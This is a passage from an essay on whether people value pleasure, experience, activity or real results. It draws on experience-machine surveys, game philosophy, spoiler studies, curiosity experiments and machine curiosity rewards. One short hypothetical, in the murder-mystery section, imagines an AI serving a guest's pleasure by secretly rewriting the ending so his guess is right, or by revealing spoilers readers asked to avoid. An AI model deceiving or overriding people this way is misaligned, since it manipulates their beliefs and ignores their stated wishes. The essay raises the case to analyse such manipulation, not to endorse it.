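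Rowland, like Weijers, also told respondents that people in the machine feel they are striving for goals although they "didn't really do these things". This would give someone who holds the activity view a reason to choose reality. But the machine also takes away real friends and real results, and neither study separates these losses.

### When friends and family have already gone

Weijers later tested one of them. He offered 140 American Mechanical Turk workers a permanent place in a machine where they would have far more enjoyable experiences and no illness. The experiences would include improved versions of their favourite people. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own, and that they would have no further contact with them either way. In this group,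 68% said they should accept.

In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) concludes that people matter more to us than reality does. The 26-point change does suggest that many people who refuse the offer want to keep their relationships. But respondents in the first version could have had simulated friends, and 58% still refused. Some of them presumably wanted their *real* friends, which is also a way of caring about reality. In the second version, their real friends are no longer in the world outside, so only simulated ones are available.

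This limits what we can infer about the player and the biologist from a refusal to enter the machine. If a woman refuses because her sister is outside, her choice doesn't show whether she cares if her puzzles are real. If her sister were no longer outside, she might happily solve simulated crosswords for the rest of her life.

### Pills instead of machines

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the experience machine with less invasive offers, including an *experience pill* and a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. About 29% of respondents accepted the machine, but 53% accepted the experience pill.

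Fear of tanks and electrodes may explain part of this, since pills are familiar and people can take them at home. But the two offers also differ in what people would give up. The pill changes how a person feels without changing what she perceives, so she can go on living in the real world. On the activity view, a player could accept the pill without contradiction, because she would still be solving her puzzles and enjoying them more.

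The pill that Stock described to Yudkowsky was supposed to replace scientific work, but a biologist who accepts Hindriks and Douven's experience pill may simply want to enjoy his experiments more. The 53% figure therefore doesn't measure how many people would give up discovery for its joy. Their pill tests whether people think their feelings need to fit their circumstances, which is a different question from whether their circumstances need to be real.

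### Do philosophers answer any better?

Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found little sign that philosophers follow the instructions more closely than laypeople, even though they are used to strange examples. Philosophers, too, gave inconsistent answers across different versions of the machine, and they were only slightly more consistent than laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople showed some failure to imagine the case as described. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

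In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academic philosophers whether they would enter the experience machine. Including those who only leaned one way, about 77% said no and 13% said yes. The question was a single line with none of Weijers's precautions against confounds. Philosophers have also had decades to learn the expected answer, since textbooks commonly present the machine as a refutation of hedonism. The survey is good evidence of what philosophers say, but Löhr's results give little reason to trust their answers more than anyone else's.

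### What people would choose and what would make them happier

Economists have asked people about choice and happiness separately, using fairly ordinary options. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones (2012) gave people pairs of options, such as a job that pays $80,000 and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep and one that pays $140,000 and leaves time for six. Respondents said which they would choose and which they thought would give them greater happiness or satisfaction with life.

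The two answers agreed in about 83% of cases. When a choice set money against something else, such as sleep, people tended to choose the money more often than they expected it to make them happier. Participants also predicted how each option would affect other parts of their lives. The effects they expected on their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness helped to explain their choices, even after allowing for how happy they expected to be.

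Unfamiliar technology can't explain these answers, because everyone knows what it is like to be short of sleep. The 17% are therefore a useful check on the machine studies, and they are evidence that people don't always choose what they expect to make them happiest. The 83% are less informative, because happiness and whatever else they cared about led to the same choice.

Even the 17% don't specifically support the activity view. Someone who takes the tiring job to support her children is thinking of her family, and someone who takes it for the status may care little about the work. A good enough simulation could also provide a *sense* of purpose, so a person who gives up some happiness for it could still hold the experience view. These choices were hypothetical too, so people may have reported what they thought sensible rather than what they would really choose.

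### Do people value reality or distrust the machine?

De Brigard still prefers the second explanation. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) adds risk aversion to status quo bias as a reason for refusing the machine, and cites virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. A cautious hedonist might well refuse the machine, because they know roughly what their present life is like but have only a promise of the machine's pleasures, and a permanent choice would leave no way back if that promise were false.

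There is good evidence that distrust plays a part in the refusals. A third of Weijers's refusers doubted or ignored what the scenario promised, and many more people accept the offer when the wording is clearer, so the refusals can't all count as evidence that people value reality. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes hedonists who go further and conclude from the different versions of the scenario that there is no widespread intuition against hedonism.

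That conclusion is too strong. Distrust doesn't explain why so many of Rowland's respondents chose reality for Boris when they knew the machine was safe and just as pleasant, or why they wrote that reality matters in itself. It also doesn't explain why about half of De Brigard's students would leave the only life they knew for one they had been told nothing about. Overall, the evidence suggests that most people value reality to some degree and that many would give it up for enough pleasure. It doesn't show that the majority are right about how they would feel inside the machine, since nobody has tried one.

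### The people who accept

The table lists the share of respondents who chose the machine or the pill in each version. The percentages come from different samples and wordings, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Version | Chose the machine or pill | What else could explain the answers |
|---|---|---|
| One-line question to philosophers (PhilPapers) | 13% | Textbook consensus, and all the problems with Nozick's version |
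| Nozick's machine, for oneself (Weijers) | 16% | Status quo bias, fear of malfunction, duties to others |
| Short version of the machine (Hindriks and Douven) | 29% | Fear of the technology, status quo bias |
| Clearer version, for oneself (Weijers) | 42% | Attachment to one's present life and friends |
| The same, with friends and family gone (Weijers) | 68% | Reality is now much lonelier |
| Boris, with a more enjoyable machine (Weijers) | 54.5% | A large difference in pleasure, and advice to a stranger |
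| Boris, with equal pleasure (Rowland) | 10% | Reality costs nothing, and no box for "no difference" |
| Already inside, real life unknown (De Brigard) | 46% | Status quo bias towards the machine, curiosity |
| Already inside, real life in prison (De Brigard) | 87% | Prison is unpleasant |
| Already inside, real life in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% | Status quo bias towards the machine |
| Experience pill (Hindriks and Douven) | 53% | People who take the pill keep their real lives |

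In every version of the question that offers people a pleasanter life than their own, at least a sizeable minority accepts, and in some versions a majority does. Even with Nozick's wording, which gives people the most reasons to refuse, about one student in six would enter the machine. Some of these students may hold the pleasure view or the experience view, while others may value reality a good deal and still prefer the pleasanter life. The claim that most people would refuse is a poor guide to what a particular player or biologist would do.

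Weijers looked for traits that distinguish the people who accept. In his sample of 140, each step up a scale of interest in virtual reality was associated with about 37% lower odds of staying out. People who had felt depressed during the past week were also more likely to accept, as were those who scored higher on closed-mindedness, while people who said they were flourishing were more likely to stay out. If the link with depression is real, some people may accept because their present lives are painful, and they might answer differently if their lives improved.

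Weijers tested a large number of traits and had not yet corrected for this, so some of these links may be due to chance. One result also fits badly with his explanation that people mainly stay out to keep their friends. Among people who gave similar answers to the other questions about flourishing, those with more supportive and rewarding relationships were more likely to accept the machine, even when their friends were still outside. If his explanation were right, they should have been the most reluctant to enter.

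## What people want from games

Nobody has used an experience machine, so people answering surveys about it can only guess. Games are familiar, and players regularly turn down easier ways to get what they seem to want. A golfer may take ninety strokes to get a ball into eighteen holes when she could carry it to each hole and drop it in.

The philosopher Bernard Suits built this oddity into his definition of a game in *The Grasshopper* (1978). Thomas Hurka explains the definition with the example of golf in *Games and the Good*, where he and Tasioulas disagree about why games are worth playing. A golfer's goal, getting the ball into the hole, can be described without mentioning golf. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of doing this, such as carrying the ball there by hand. She accepts the rules willingly because she couldn't play golf without them. This last condition excludes a farmer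 who harvests his field by hand only because he can't afford a machine. He also reaches his goal inefficiently, but he would be glad to stop. Suits summarises playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

The woman who has been stuck on her puzzle since dinner fits this definition. Suppose a level ends when every crate stands on a marked square. She could copy the moves from a website, but she wants to work them out. Some things people call games fit less well. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen points out in *Games and the art of agency* that some role-playing games are mainly about telling a story and seem to involve no obstacles.

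Suits's definition also complicates the result view, because the player might want the crates on their squares or might want to have got them there herself by the permitted moves. Someone else could move the crates for her, but she has to play to solve the puzzle herself. People who say they play to win usually mean that they want to win by the rules, which also requires playing. The result view fits better when someone wants what normally comes with a win, such as prize money or access to the next level, and is content to get it by copying a solution.

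### Trying to win without caring about winning

Nguyen distinguishes two reasons for playing. In *achievement play*, people want to win, either for the sake of winning or for the money or honour that follows. In *striving play*, they adopt the goal of winning so that they can experience the struggle. One person can do both at once, for example by playing poker for both the money and the joy of the struggle.

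People usually choose an activity because it achieves a goal, but in striving play they choose a goal for the sake of the activity. Someone who needs to be in town by nine takes a route because it gets her there, and would prefer a shorter one. A marathon runner aims for the finish line because she wants to run the 42 kilometres, so she would refuse a taxi there.

Her interest in the finish line is also temporary. Nguyen describes friends who open a new board game and read that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. None of them cared about green tokens before they sat down. They try hard to collect them during the game, and stop caring once it is over and the tokens are back in their plastic bag.

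Nguyen argues that these players don't simply want to win, even for an hour, and he points to the choices players make between games. He and his wife used to play racquetball. He supposes that they are evenly matched and that a professional offers free lessons to him alone. An achievement player should accept, since he would win more often. Nguyen thinks he could reasonably refuse, because lopsided games would be no fun. He also describes *stupid games*, which are fun only if people try to win but are most fun when they fail. In Twister, players try to keep their balance, and the funniest moment comes when they all collapse on top of each other.

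During the game, though, a striving player has to treat winning almost as a terminal value. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old boy who was enjoying beating his father at Monopoly so much that he gave him money whenever he was about to lose, to keep the game going. Adults who reasoned like this would never become fully absorbed in a game. Much as in the paradox of hedonism, players get what they want only if they stop thinking about it.

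Real players are often less detached about winning than this. Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, notes that many golfers want to face pressure, and that most people feel little pressure unless something outside the game is at stake, so even amateurs play for money. In other games, high stakes would ruin the fun. Currie (2021), in *Misaligned education*, imagines a party game in which guests with paper bags on their heads stumble around trying to pull off each other's bags. If the rich host then offers the winner a collection of Fabergé eggs, everyone will try to win, but hardly anyone will still enjoy how silly the game is.

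### The struggle or the joy of it

Nguyen's wording leaves open whether people engaged in striving play value the experience or the activity, though striving play sounds like the activity view. He writes that we can take on ends "for the sake of the experience of pursuing them", and soon afterwards that we sometimes adopt a goal "for the sake of the activity of pursuing that end". In University of Utah Magazine's *The Science and Art of Play*, he says, "So much of the joy of life is being caught in the struggle," which a hedonist could accept.

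All these readings are possible because striving players may want the struggle for the sake of something else. Nguyen counts people who run marathons for their health as striving players. Those who run for pleasure also qualify, but if pleasure is all they want, they should give up running for a pill that feels better.

Nguyen is most interested in players who want an aesthetic experience. Anyone who understands chess can admire an elegant move, but only the player knows what it was like to find it. When her abilities are barely enough to solve the problem, she feels a harmony between herself and the challenge. Nguyen thinks designers can make games to produce this feeling, which ordinary work seldom provides.

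Hurka objects that players often don't experience the things they do best. Golfers learn to follow the same routine before every putt, so that a putt to win a championship feels like any other. If this works, they cope with the pressure without noticing it. The American footballer Gale Sayers said of his famous runs, "I have no idea what I do." A golfer who is proud of holding her nerve seems to value something she took care not to experience, which fits the activity view better than the experience view. But she may have wanted the routine only because it helped her win, and she can still enjoy looking back on the putt.

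His other objection is that if climbers mainly wanted the feeling of harmony, a beginner would have little reason to get better. A beginner on an easy climb and an expert on a very hard one may both be at the limit of their abilities, so they should feel the same harmony. But Hurka admits that experts make more graceful moves, and a beginner might practise to feel herself making them. She might also get bored with easy climbs. So the fact that climbers practise doesn't rule out the experience view or the pleasure view.

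### Hurka's case for difficulty

Hurka thinks that succeeding at something difficult is good in itself, apart from any pleasure it gives. He observes that tying a shoelace isn't normally an achievement, and that building a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale. Much of the difference seems to be difficulty. People inside Nozick's machine think they are climbing Everest but never reach any real goal, and Hurka takes this to show that it is good to change the world as one intended. He compares this with knowledge, which also requires a match between the mind and the world.

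He gives a deliberately artificial way to measure achievement. Each goal a person reaches is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Suppose the player finishes her level by clearing two rooms, and has to open two doors to clear each room. The four doors are worth 1 each, the two rooms 3 each and the finished level 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected successes would be worth only 7. If she clears both rooms but fails at the last step, she loses 7 units and keeps 10. If she could finish the level without any intermediate steps, it might be worth only 1. In this model, most of the value comes from how she reaches the result, but she has to reach it to get full value.

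Hurka adds that it is good to love a good thing for what makes it good. A player who chooses a puzzle because it is hard therefore gains something that a bored professional who plays only for money does not.

This is a theory of what is good, so it could be true even if most people play for fun. Hurka starts from an attitude that many people share, admiration for great athletes and chess players. But people admire skills they have no wish to acquire, so their admiration doesn't show why they play. Hurka (2019) also counts pleasure, understanding and love as good, along with achievement, and says that games are fun but "also something more".

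Hurka infers that difficulty must be the point of games from the fact that their rules make them harder. Nguyen replies that designers may want the difficulty for the experiences it produces, and that an easier game can also be worthwhile, for example because it gives players a sense of power. In his half of *Games and the Good*, John Tasioulas argues that play, not achievement, is the main good in games.

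### How players feel

*PowerWash Simulator* suggests that players don't always want difficulty. The player uses a pressure washer to clean Ferris wheels and skateparks. One reviewer plays it when tired and not in the mood "to compete or struggle in any way". Pleasure, or at least relaxation, explains this more naturally than achievement does.

Vuorre, Ballou and colleagues (2024), in *Affective Uplift During Video Game Play*, measured how players of this game feel. They worked with its developer on a research edition in which pop-up messages asked, "How are you feeling right now?" Players answered on a sliding scale from "very bad" (0) to "very good" (1), sometimes before they started and up to six times an hour during play. The analysis used 162,325 answers from 8,695 adults in 67,328 sessions. On average, mood rose by 0.034, from 0.749 at the start of a session to 0.783 during play, and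 most of the rise came in the first 15 minutes. The researchers estimate that about 72% of similar players feel better during play.

These people were playing a game they owned, at times they chose, which makes the study more realistic than most laboratory work. But the study had no comparison group. Players may have felt better because they had just finished work, and reading a book might have helped as much. Those who started in a low mood improved the most, but people who report an unusually low mood are often closer to their normal mood a little later anyway. The study may also understate the gain, if players had already cheered up because they were about to play.

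The gain is slightly larger than other researchers have found for some pastimes, but smaller than for many others. Vuorre and colleagues cite increases of about 2% for watching television or reading, 7 to 9% for listening to music, 9% for a walk and 11% for exercise. The comparison is rough because those figures compare mood during an activity with a person's average mood, not with their mood just beforehand. If it holds, someone who only wanted to feel better would often do better to go for a walk. People keep playing anyway, but this is only weak evidence that they want something else, since a walk takes more effort and depends on the weather.

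Vuorre and colleagues suggest that gaming is mostly a way to recover from daily stress, and that most players have other activities that would work about as well. If so, a player who wants only to unwind should be willing to swap the game for one of them. But the woman stuck on her puzzle might refuse to swap it for a pleasant film, even if she is frustrated for most of the evening. We can't learn why from an average over thousands of people cleaning virtual skateparks.

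### Competence, freedom and company

Psychologists have also studied what makes games enjoyable. According to *self-determination theory*, people have basic needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness, or roughly, to act by choice, to be good at what they do and to be connected to others. *The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski, 2006) applied the theory to players. In its first three studies, feelings of autonomy and competence in a game were associated with enjoying it and with changes in well-being from before play to after. In the fourth, a survey of an online community with experience of multiplayer games, each of the three needs independently predicted enjoyment and future play.

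Rogers (2015), in *The motivational pull of video game feedback, rules, and social interaction*, went further by varying the game. Flexible rules made people feel competent, and social elements made them feel connected to others. Both feelings led to enjoyment, though the evidence for this step is weaker than for the first because Rogers did not change the feelings directly, only the games. Vuorre and colleagues also cite work on *Animal Crossing: New Horizons* and a *Plants vs. Zombies* game, in which players whose needs were better satisfied reported greater well-being, regardless of how long they played.

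This research helps to explain where the pleasure comes from, but a defender of any of the four views could accept it. A player may want to feel good, with feeling competent as one way to do so, or she may want to *be* competent and feel good when she is. The questionnaires measure how competent people feel, so a player might give the same answers if the designer had secretly weakened her opponents as she would if she had really improved.

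Some of the experiences players value most are not especially pleasant. Devasia, Kenderova and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Not Be This Version of Myself Today*, asked 166 people to describe a very meaningful gaming experience. They explain that such experiences typically mix positive and negative feelings, and cite earlier research in which players were moved by loss and sadness. They also criticise a common questionnaire for assuming that only multiplayer features satisfy the need for relatedness, since many games people find meaningful are single-player. Crawford and Brock, in *Just Fun and Games?*, similarly argue that people can play without having fun.

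Some players seem to want sadness as part of a game's story, rather than just putting up with it for the sake of something more pleasant, which suggests that they care about more than pleasure. But a simulated story can be as sad as any other, so this evidence supports the experience view at least as much as the activity view. A hedonist might also say that being moved is itself a kind of pleasure.

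### Refusing an easy win

Chess engines have played better than any human for years, and people still play chess. If they only wanted good moves, they could let an engine choose them. Nguyen similarly remarks that basketball players don't go to the court after hours with a ladder and put the ball through the hoop as often as they like. Most people would also be annoyed if a friend or an AI finished their video game level while they were out of the room.

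These everyday observations don't measure how many people would refuse an easy win. Some people accept one, such as those who use an engine to cheat at online chess. They presumably want the rating, or to look like winners, more than they want to play the game.

The refusals count strongly against the result view. They count less against the pleasure view, because watching someone else win is usually dull. Nguyen himself refuses the racquetball lessons because they would make his games unenjoyable. A player whose friend finishes her level for her loses both the activity and the pleasure, so her annoyance doesn't show which loss she minds.

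We can separate the two only if the player doesn't know she is being helped. Suppose a chess program deliberately blunders whenever she is about to lose. She wins, suspects nothing and goes to bed delighted. On the pleasure view, she had a good evening, and the only risk is that she finds out. On the activity view, she didn't get what she wanted, which was to beat a program playing as well as it could at her chosen level.

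Many players would probably switch this feature off if they knew about it, even though they would then lose more often. That would be better evidence for the activity view than their refusal of a ladder. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because a player enjoys winning less if she knows that the program might be losing on purpose. We would also have to see whether she still wanted the feature off if we offered to make her forget about it.

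### The murder mystery

What a player wants can also depend on what she knows. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong says he would usually prefer not to know who the killer is at the start of a murder mystery show, and would definitely not want to know if he were taking part in a murder mystery dinner. The same is true of games in which players hide information from each other. Lots of people watch sport live, but far fewer go back to random old matches whose results they already know.

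If an AI tells a guest at a murder-mystery dinner who the killer is during the first course, it ruins his evening. The AI might assume that telling him does no harm, because information normally helps people get what they want. It would also tell him if its only goal were that he know the answer by midnight. He does want to know by then, but he wants to begin in ignorance, collect clues and work it out. To represent this, a utility function has to rank whole evenings, not just how they end.

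A hedonist will say that the guest has no real preference about knowledge and simply enjoys finding things out. Armstrong doesn't think all the guest's preferences reduce to pleasure, but he points out that even if they did, an AI that served only the guest's pleasure would still have to control what the guest knows. Suppose the guest would get 10 units of pleasure from an evening of guessing and 4 if he knew the killer from the start. The AI should then keep the name from him, and perhaps seat him away from the friend who played the same mystery last week. It also can't ask him whether he wants to know that a particular character is the killer, because the question would give away the answer.

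The guest may be happy with all this, especially if he has told the AI in general terms that he wants no hints. But an AI that served only his pleasure might go further. It could wait for him to name a suspect and then rewrite the ending to make him right. He would feel the joy of solving the case, although there had been nothing to solve. On the activity view, the AI would have to choose the killer in advance and allow him to name the wrong person.

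### Do spoilers reduce enjoyment?

The 10 and the 4 are invented, and for some stories the real numbers may be in the opposite order. In *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories*, Leavitt and Christenfeld (2011) had more than 800 students read short stories, and found that people enjoyed a story more if they first read a paragraph giving away the ending. The Association for Psychological Science's *Spoiler Alert* describes three experiments with 12 stories, including mysteries and stories with an ironic twist. Spoilers increased enjoyment at least somewhat for 11 of the 12.

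OnFiction (2011) reports that the spoiler boosted enjoyment only when it was separate from the story, and made no difference when the researchers worked the same paragraph into the story. They suggested that a spoiler might make the story easier to follow, or that readers might enjoy looking forward to what they knew was coming. Leavitt and Christenfeld reported similar results in a second paper, with a few qualifications. Because it comes from the same two researchers, it is not an independent replication and adds only a little to the case that the effect is general.

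If the effect is real, an AI that maximised readers' pleasure should sometimes give away the ending even when they have asked it not to. It would still have to manage what they know, as Armstrong says, but sometimes by telling them things they didn't want to hear.

Most people still think that spoilers ruin stories. They may be wrong about what they would enjoy, and would find it hard to discover the mistake, since nobody can read the same story for the first time both with and without a spoiler. They may also want to discover the ending for themselves, even if that means giving up a little pleasure. One could test this by telling readers about the experiments and then offering them a spoiler. Those who believed the results and still refused would be like Yudkowsky when he refused the pill, though they would be giving up far less pleasure.

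The pleasure view could explain even these refusals. Taking the spoiler would deprive a reader of the surprise for good, but if she avoids it, she can enjoy the surprise now and reread the story later, when she knows how it ends.

It is also doubtful that the results apply to puzzles. A reader reaches the end of a story whether or not she has guessed it, and knowing the ending may help her follow the plot. The dinner guest and the puzzle player are trying to work something out. If someone tells the player where every crate goes, she can only copy the moves.

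## What people want from science

Science can offer people a truth that nobody knew before, which games mostly can't. A protein behaves as it does whether or not anyone studies it, so a biologist may discover something about it that nobody knew. Someone who solves a crossword only finds out what its setter already knew.

The biologist might want the thrill of a clean result, which fits the pleasure view. He might want to investigate, including designing experiments and working out why they failed, which fits the activity view. He might want the truth to be known by someone, no matter who, which fits the result view. Or he might want to be the one who finds out. This fits none of the views neatly, because he wants a particular result but wants to reach it himself, much like a player who wants to win by the rules.

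On a good day he gets all four. He gets only some of them if his discovery turns out to be false or somebody had already made it.

### When the discovery was false

Suppose the biologist's fourth run works, and he concludes that the protein repairs damaged DNA. He is elated, and the paper wins a prize. Two years later he learns that a contaminated reagent produced the whole effect, but this doesn't undo the joy he has already had.

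If he wanted only the thrill, those two years were as good as if the discovery had been real. The bad news hurts, and he would have been better off never hearing it. If he wanted to investigate, he did so, though he may wish he had done it more carefully. If he wanted to find out what the protein does, he had already failed on the evening he celebrated. If he wanted the truth to be known, he has made matters worse, because other laboratories have spent two years building on his mistake.

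Nearly any scientist would be upset by such news, but that alone doesn't tell us much, because the biologist also stands to lose his prize, his reputation and perhaps his funding. Asking him in advance to choose between two careers would reveal more. In one he makes a celebrated discovery that is false, and nobody ever finds out. In the other he makes a real discovery and enjoys it slightly less. The choice resembles Nozick's, except that the biologist keeps his friends and his laboratory either way and doesn't have to trust a strange machine.

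Scientists check results that please them, even though another control experiment will add little to their pleasure and may end it. This suggests that they care about the truth, but they also have a selfish reason to check, since a rival may expose any error they miss. Checking is better evidence of caring about the truth when a scientist never plans to publish the result.

### When somebody already knew

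Now suppose the result is real, but a librarian discovers that another laboratory published it in 1974, in a journal that hardly anyone read. The biologist didn't know about the paper. He has had his thrill, really investigated, and found out for himself what the protein does, but he wasn't first.

So the wish to be the one who finds out may be two different wishes. An earlier discovery takes nothing from someone who wanted to find out *for himself*, but it defeats the wish to be *first*. Either way, the truth was known before he started. He can say that he confirmed a forgotten result, which is useful but less than he thought he had done.

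| What the biologist wants | The result was false | Somebody already knew |
|---|---|---|
| The thrill | Loses nothing until he hears | Loses nothing until he hears |
| To investigate | Loses little, since the work was real | Loses nothing |
| To find out for himself | Loses everything | Loses nothing |
| To be first | Loses everything | Loses everything |
| The truth to be known by someone | Loses everything, and has misled others | Already had it before he began |

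The thrill and the investigating are much the same in both cases, so we still need something like Stock's pill to separate them. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky requires a discovery to be both genuine and enjoyed. This explains why the false result is a loss, but it doesn't settle whether the 1974 paper matters.

The 1974 paper is a better test if the biologist hears about it before he starts work. If he only wants the truth to be known, he can be glad that it is and move on to another protein. If he wants to find out for himself, he might choose not to read the paper, like the dinner guest who doesn't want to hear the killer's name. Few professional scientists would do this, and they wouldn't get funding if they did. But students happily work out proofs that have been in textbooks for centuries. An AI that solved the protein overnight would put the biologist in the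 same position, and whether it helped him would depend on which he wanted.

### Paying for useless knowledge

Psychologists have measured how much discomfort people will accept for information they can't use. In *The Pandora Effect*, Hsee and Ruan (2016) argue that curious people act to resolve uncertainty even when they expect bad consequences.

In their first experiment, 54 students waited for what they thought was the real study. Researchers showed them ten pens, supposedly left over from an earlier experiment, that they could click to pass the time. Five of the pens gave an electric shock. According to Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*, 27 students knew which pens these were and 27 did not. The first group saw red stickers on the pens that gave shocks and green stickers on the rest, while the second group saw yellow stickers on all ten. The Association for Psychological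 Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* reports that students with yellow pens clicked about five on average, while the others clicked about one green pen and two red ones.

Uncertainty made people click more pens, but it brought them only slightly more pain. Five clicks on yellow pens should give about two and a half shocks, compared with two for the students who knew which pens were harmless. Oddly, those students clicked more painful pens than harmless ones. Perhaps they were bored, or wanted to know what the shock felt like.

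*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* supports the second explanation. A large majority of the people who gave themselves shocks tried all four types on offer, and many said in interviews that they were curious about how the shocks felt or didn't trust what the experimenters had told them. Fewer people shocked themselves in a study that let them sample each intensity beforehand. People seem to have shocked themselves to learn what the experience was like. That is real knowledge, but a good enough simulation could also provide it.

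In another experiment, Hsee and Ruan measured how people felt afterwards. Students saw 48 buttons on a screen. Some were labelled and played either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard, while others had a question mark and were equally likely to play either sound. Students who saw mostly question marks clicked about 39 buttons, compared with 28 for those who saw mostly labelled ones. They also reported being less happy, and people who clicked more felt worse. In an online version with hidden pictures of cockroaches and other insects, uncertainty again led people to click more and feel worse. But when people first had to predict how they would feel about their choice, they clicked less and ended up happier.

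So these people could have felt better than they did with a little forethought. This counts against the idea that people reliably choose what will make them happiest. But it doesn't show that they valued the information on reflection. If they had, predicting a bad mood would presumably have put fewer of them off. In Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*, Hsee suggests that scientists may sometimes be in the same position, pursuing research such as new weapons partly to satisfy their curiosity, without enough attention to the risks.

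### Shocks for a magic trick

In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) offered people something closer to an explanation. In their first experiment, 32 people who had not eaten for at least two hours watched 45 short videos of magic tricks and looked at 45 pictures of food. After each one, they rated how curious they were about the solution or how much they wanted the food. They then saw a wheel of fortune showing their chance of winning, from one in six to five in six, and decided whether to gamble. A win gave them a token towards seeing the solution or getting the food, and a loss gave them a token towards a longer electric shock at the end. The researchers had set the shock for each person to be uncomfortable but not painful.

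People gambled less when a shock was more likely, and more when they were more curious. Hunger had a similar effect. To check whether curiosity made people too optimistic about the wheel, the researchers asked another 29 people to estimate their chances before choosing. Curious people did not give noticeably higher estimates. A further 61 people did the task in a brain scanner, some with magic tricks and some with trivia questions, and they also gambled more when they were more curious.

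We can use the tricks to rule out some of the four ends. The participants weren't taking risks so that someone would know how each trick worked, because the magician already knew. They wouldn't be the first to know either, and they did no investigating, since the experimenters would tell them the answer. That leaves knowing the answer for themselves or enjoying the moment of finding out.

The experiment can't separate wanting knowledge from wanting enjoyment. Nobody received a shock in the end, so we can't tell whether participants would have thought the solutions worth the pain. Lau and colleagues also didn't measure whether curiosity felt pleasant or unpleasant. One could try to separate them by offering people a choice between the true solution to a trick and a more delightful false one, which they would later believe. Someone who wanted only the enjoyment should take the false one.

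Some people also seek information that is likely to disappoint them. *The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, 2020) describes experiments with a game in which players pump up a balloon to win more money but lose it if the balloon bursts. Afterwards, players could find out how much they might have won. The answer was no use to them and would probably make them regret stopping so early. They still spent effort, time and even money to get it, and felt worse than if they hadn't looked.

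A hedonist can say that not knowing was unpleasant, and that people gave something up to end that feeling. But then finding out should have left them feeling better, at least once the discomfort was gone. The hedonist has to appeal instead to how people felt when they chose, as with Yudkowsky's distaste for the pill. FitzGibbon and colleagues offer a different explanation, that people can feel a strong pull towards information without expecting to enjoy it.

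They also report research by Kruger and Evans in which people were willing to listen in on conversations about themselves even when they expected insults, and were keener to get such information for themselves than for someone else. This fits a wish to know things *oneself*, and is hard to explain if people only want somebody to know the truth.

### Curiosity as a reward for learning

So far it is unclear what sort of information people are curious about. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed an answer that applies to both people and machines. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he imagines a learner that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for a shorter way to record it. Any regularity in the observations makes a shorter record possible. Someone who knows Newton's law of gravity can describe the fall of a thousand apples much more briefly than someone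 who has to record each apple's position at every moment.

The learner gets a reward whenever it finds a shorter description, in proportion to the number of *bits* (binary digits) it saves. Suppose the biologist's measurements take up 1,000 bits. He notices a pattern that reduces this to 900, and earns 100. Then he understands the mechanism, which reduces the description to 300 bits and earns him another 600. Once he has fully absorbed the mechanism, however elegant it is, he earns nothing more from the same data.

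Schmidhuber uses this to separate beauty from interest. Data are beautiful to an observer who can describe them briefly, as a mathematician admires a short proof. They are interesting while the observer is still learning to describe them more briefly. If *B* is the beauty of some data to an observer and *t* is time, then their interest is roughly

*I* = ∂*B*/∂*t*,

the rate at which the data are becoming more beautiful. He reserves the word *discovery* for an unusually large saving.

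Other researchers measure progress by how fast a learner's performance improves, rather than in bits. *The Curious U* explains that Kaplan and Oudeyer turned a practical method for machines into the hypothesis that the human brain tracks its own progress at a task and adjusts its motivation accordingly. Researchers have not agreed on a formula for learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a learner should use the size of the change in its performance and ignore the direction. A biologist whose predictions suddenly got worse would then have a reason to look more closely.

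In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 382 people. On each turn, participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked and heard at once whether they were right. The monsters came from four families. In the easiest, one visible feature determined the answer. The second had an extra, irrelevant feature, and the third required people to combine two features. In the fourth, the answers were random, so there was nothing to learn. After some practice with each family, participants played 250 turns, choosing freely which family to play on each one.

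The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 could do whatever they wanted, and 52 of them still mastered all three learnable families. Everyone received a dollar regardless of how well they did.

To explain the choices, Ten and colleagues assumed that each family *i* had a utility of

*U*ᵢ = *w*₁ × PCᵢ + *w*₂ × LPᵢ,

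where PC is the share of correct answers over the person's last 15 turns with that family, and LP is how much this share changed between the earlier and later of those turns. They estimated the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ separately for each person. A model with both terms explained the choices better than a model with only one for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of the others, after excluding 17 people who had mastered nothing.

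This is decent evidence that people's choices depend on their progress, but weaker evidence that most people are drawn to progress. The average weight on learning progress was only slightly above zero and varied a lot between people, so some of them probably avoided the families where they were improving. About 64% of the people whose choices did follow progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose whatever they got wrong most often. But nobody assigned people to these strategies, so better learners may simply have had more progress to follow.

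Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found something similar with a different task. Participants were more likely to stay in an environment when they were learning more from it.

### The noisy television

A simpler design would reward a machine for being surprised, because a machine that can't predict what it will see next presumably has something to learn. This design fails if the machine comes across a television showing random static, which is known as the *noisy TV problem*.

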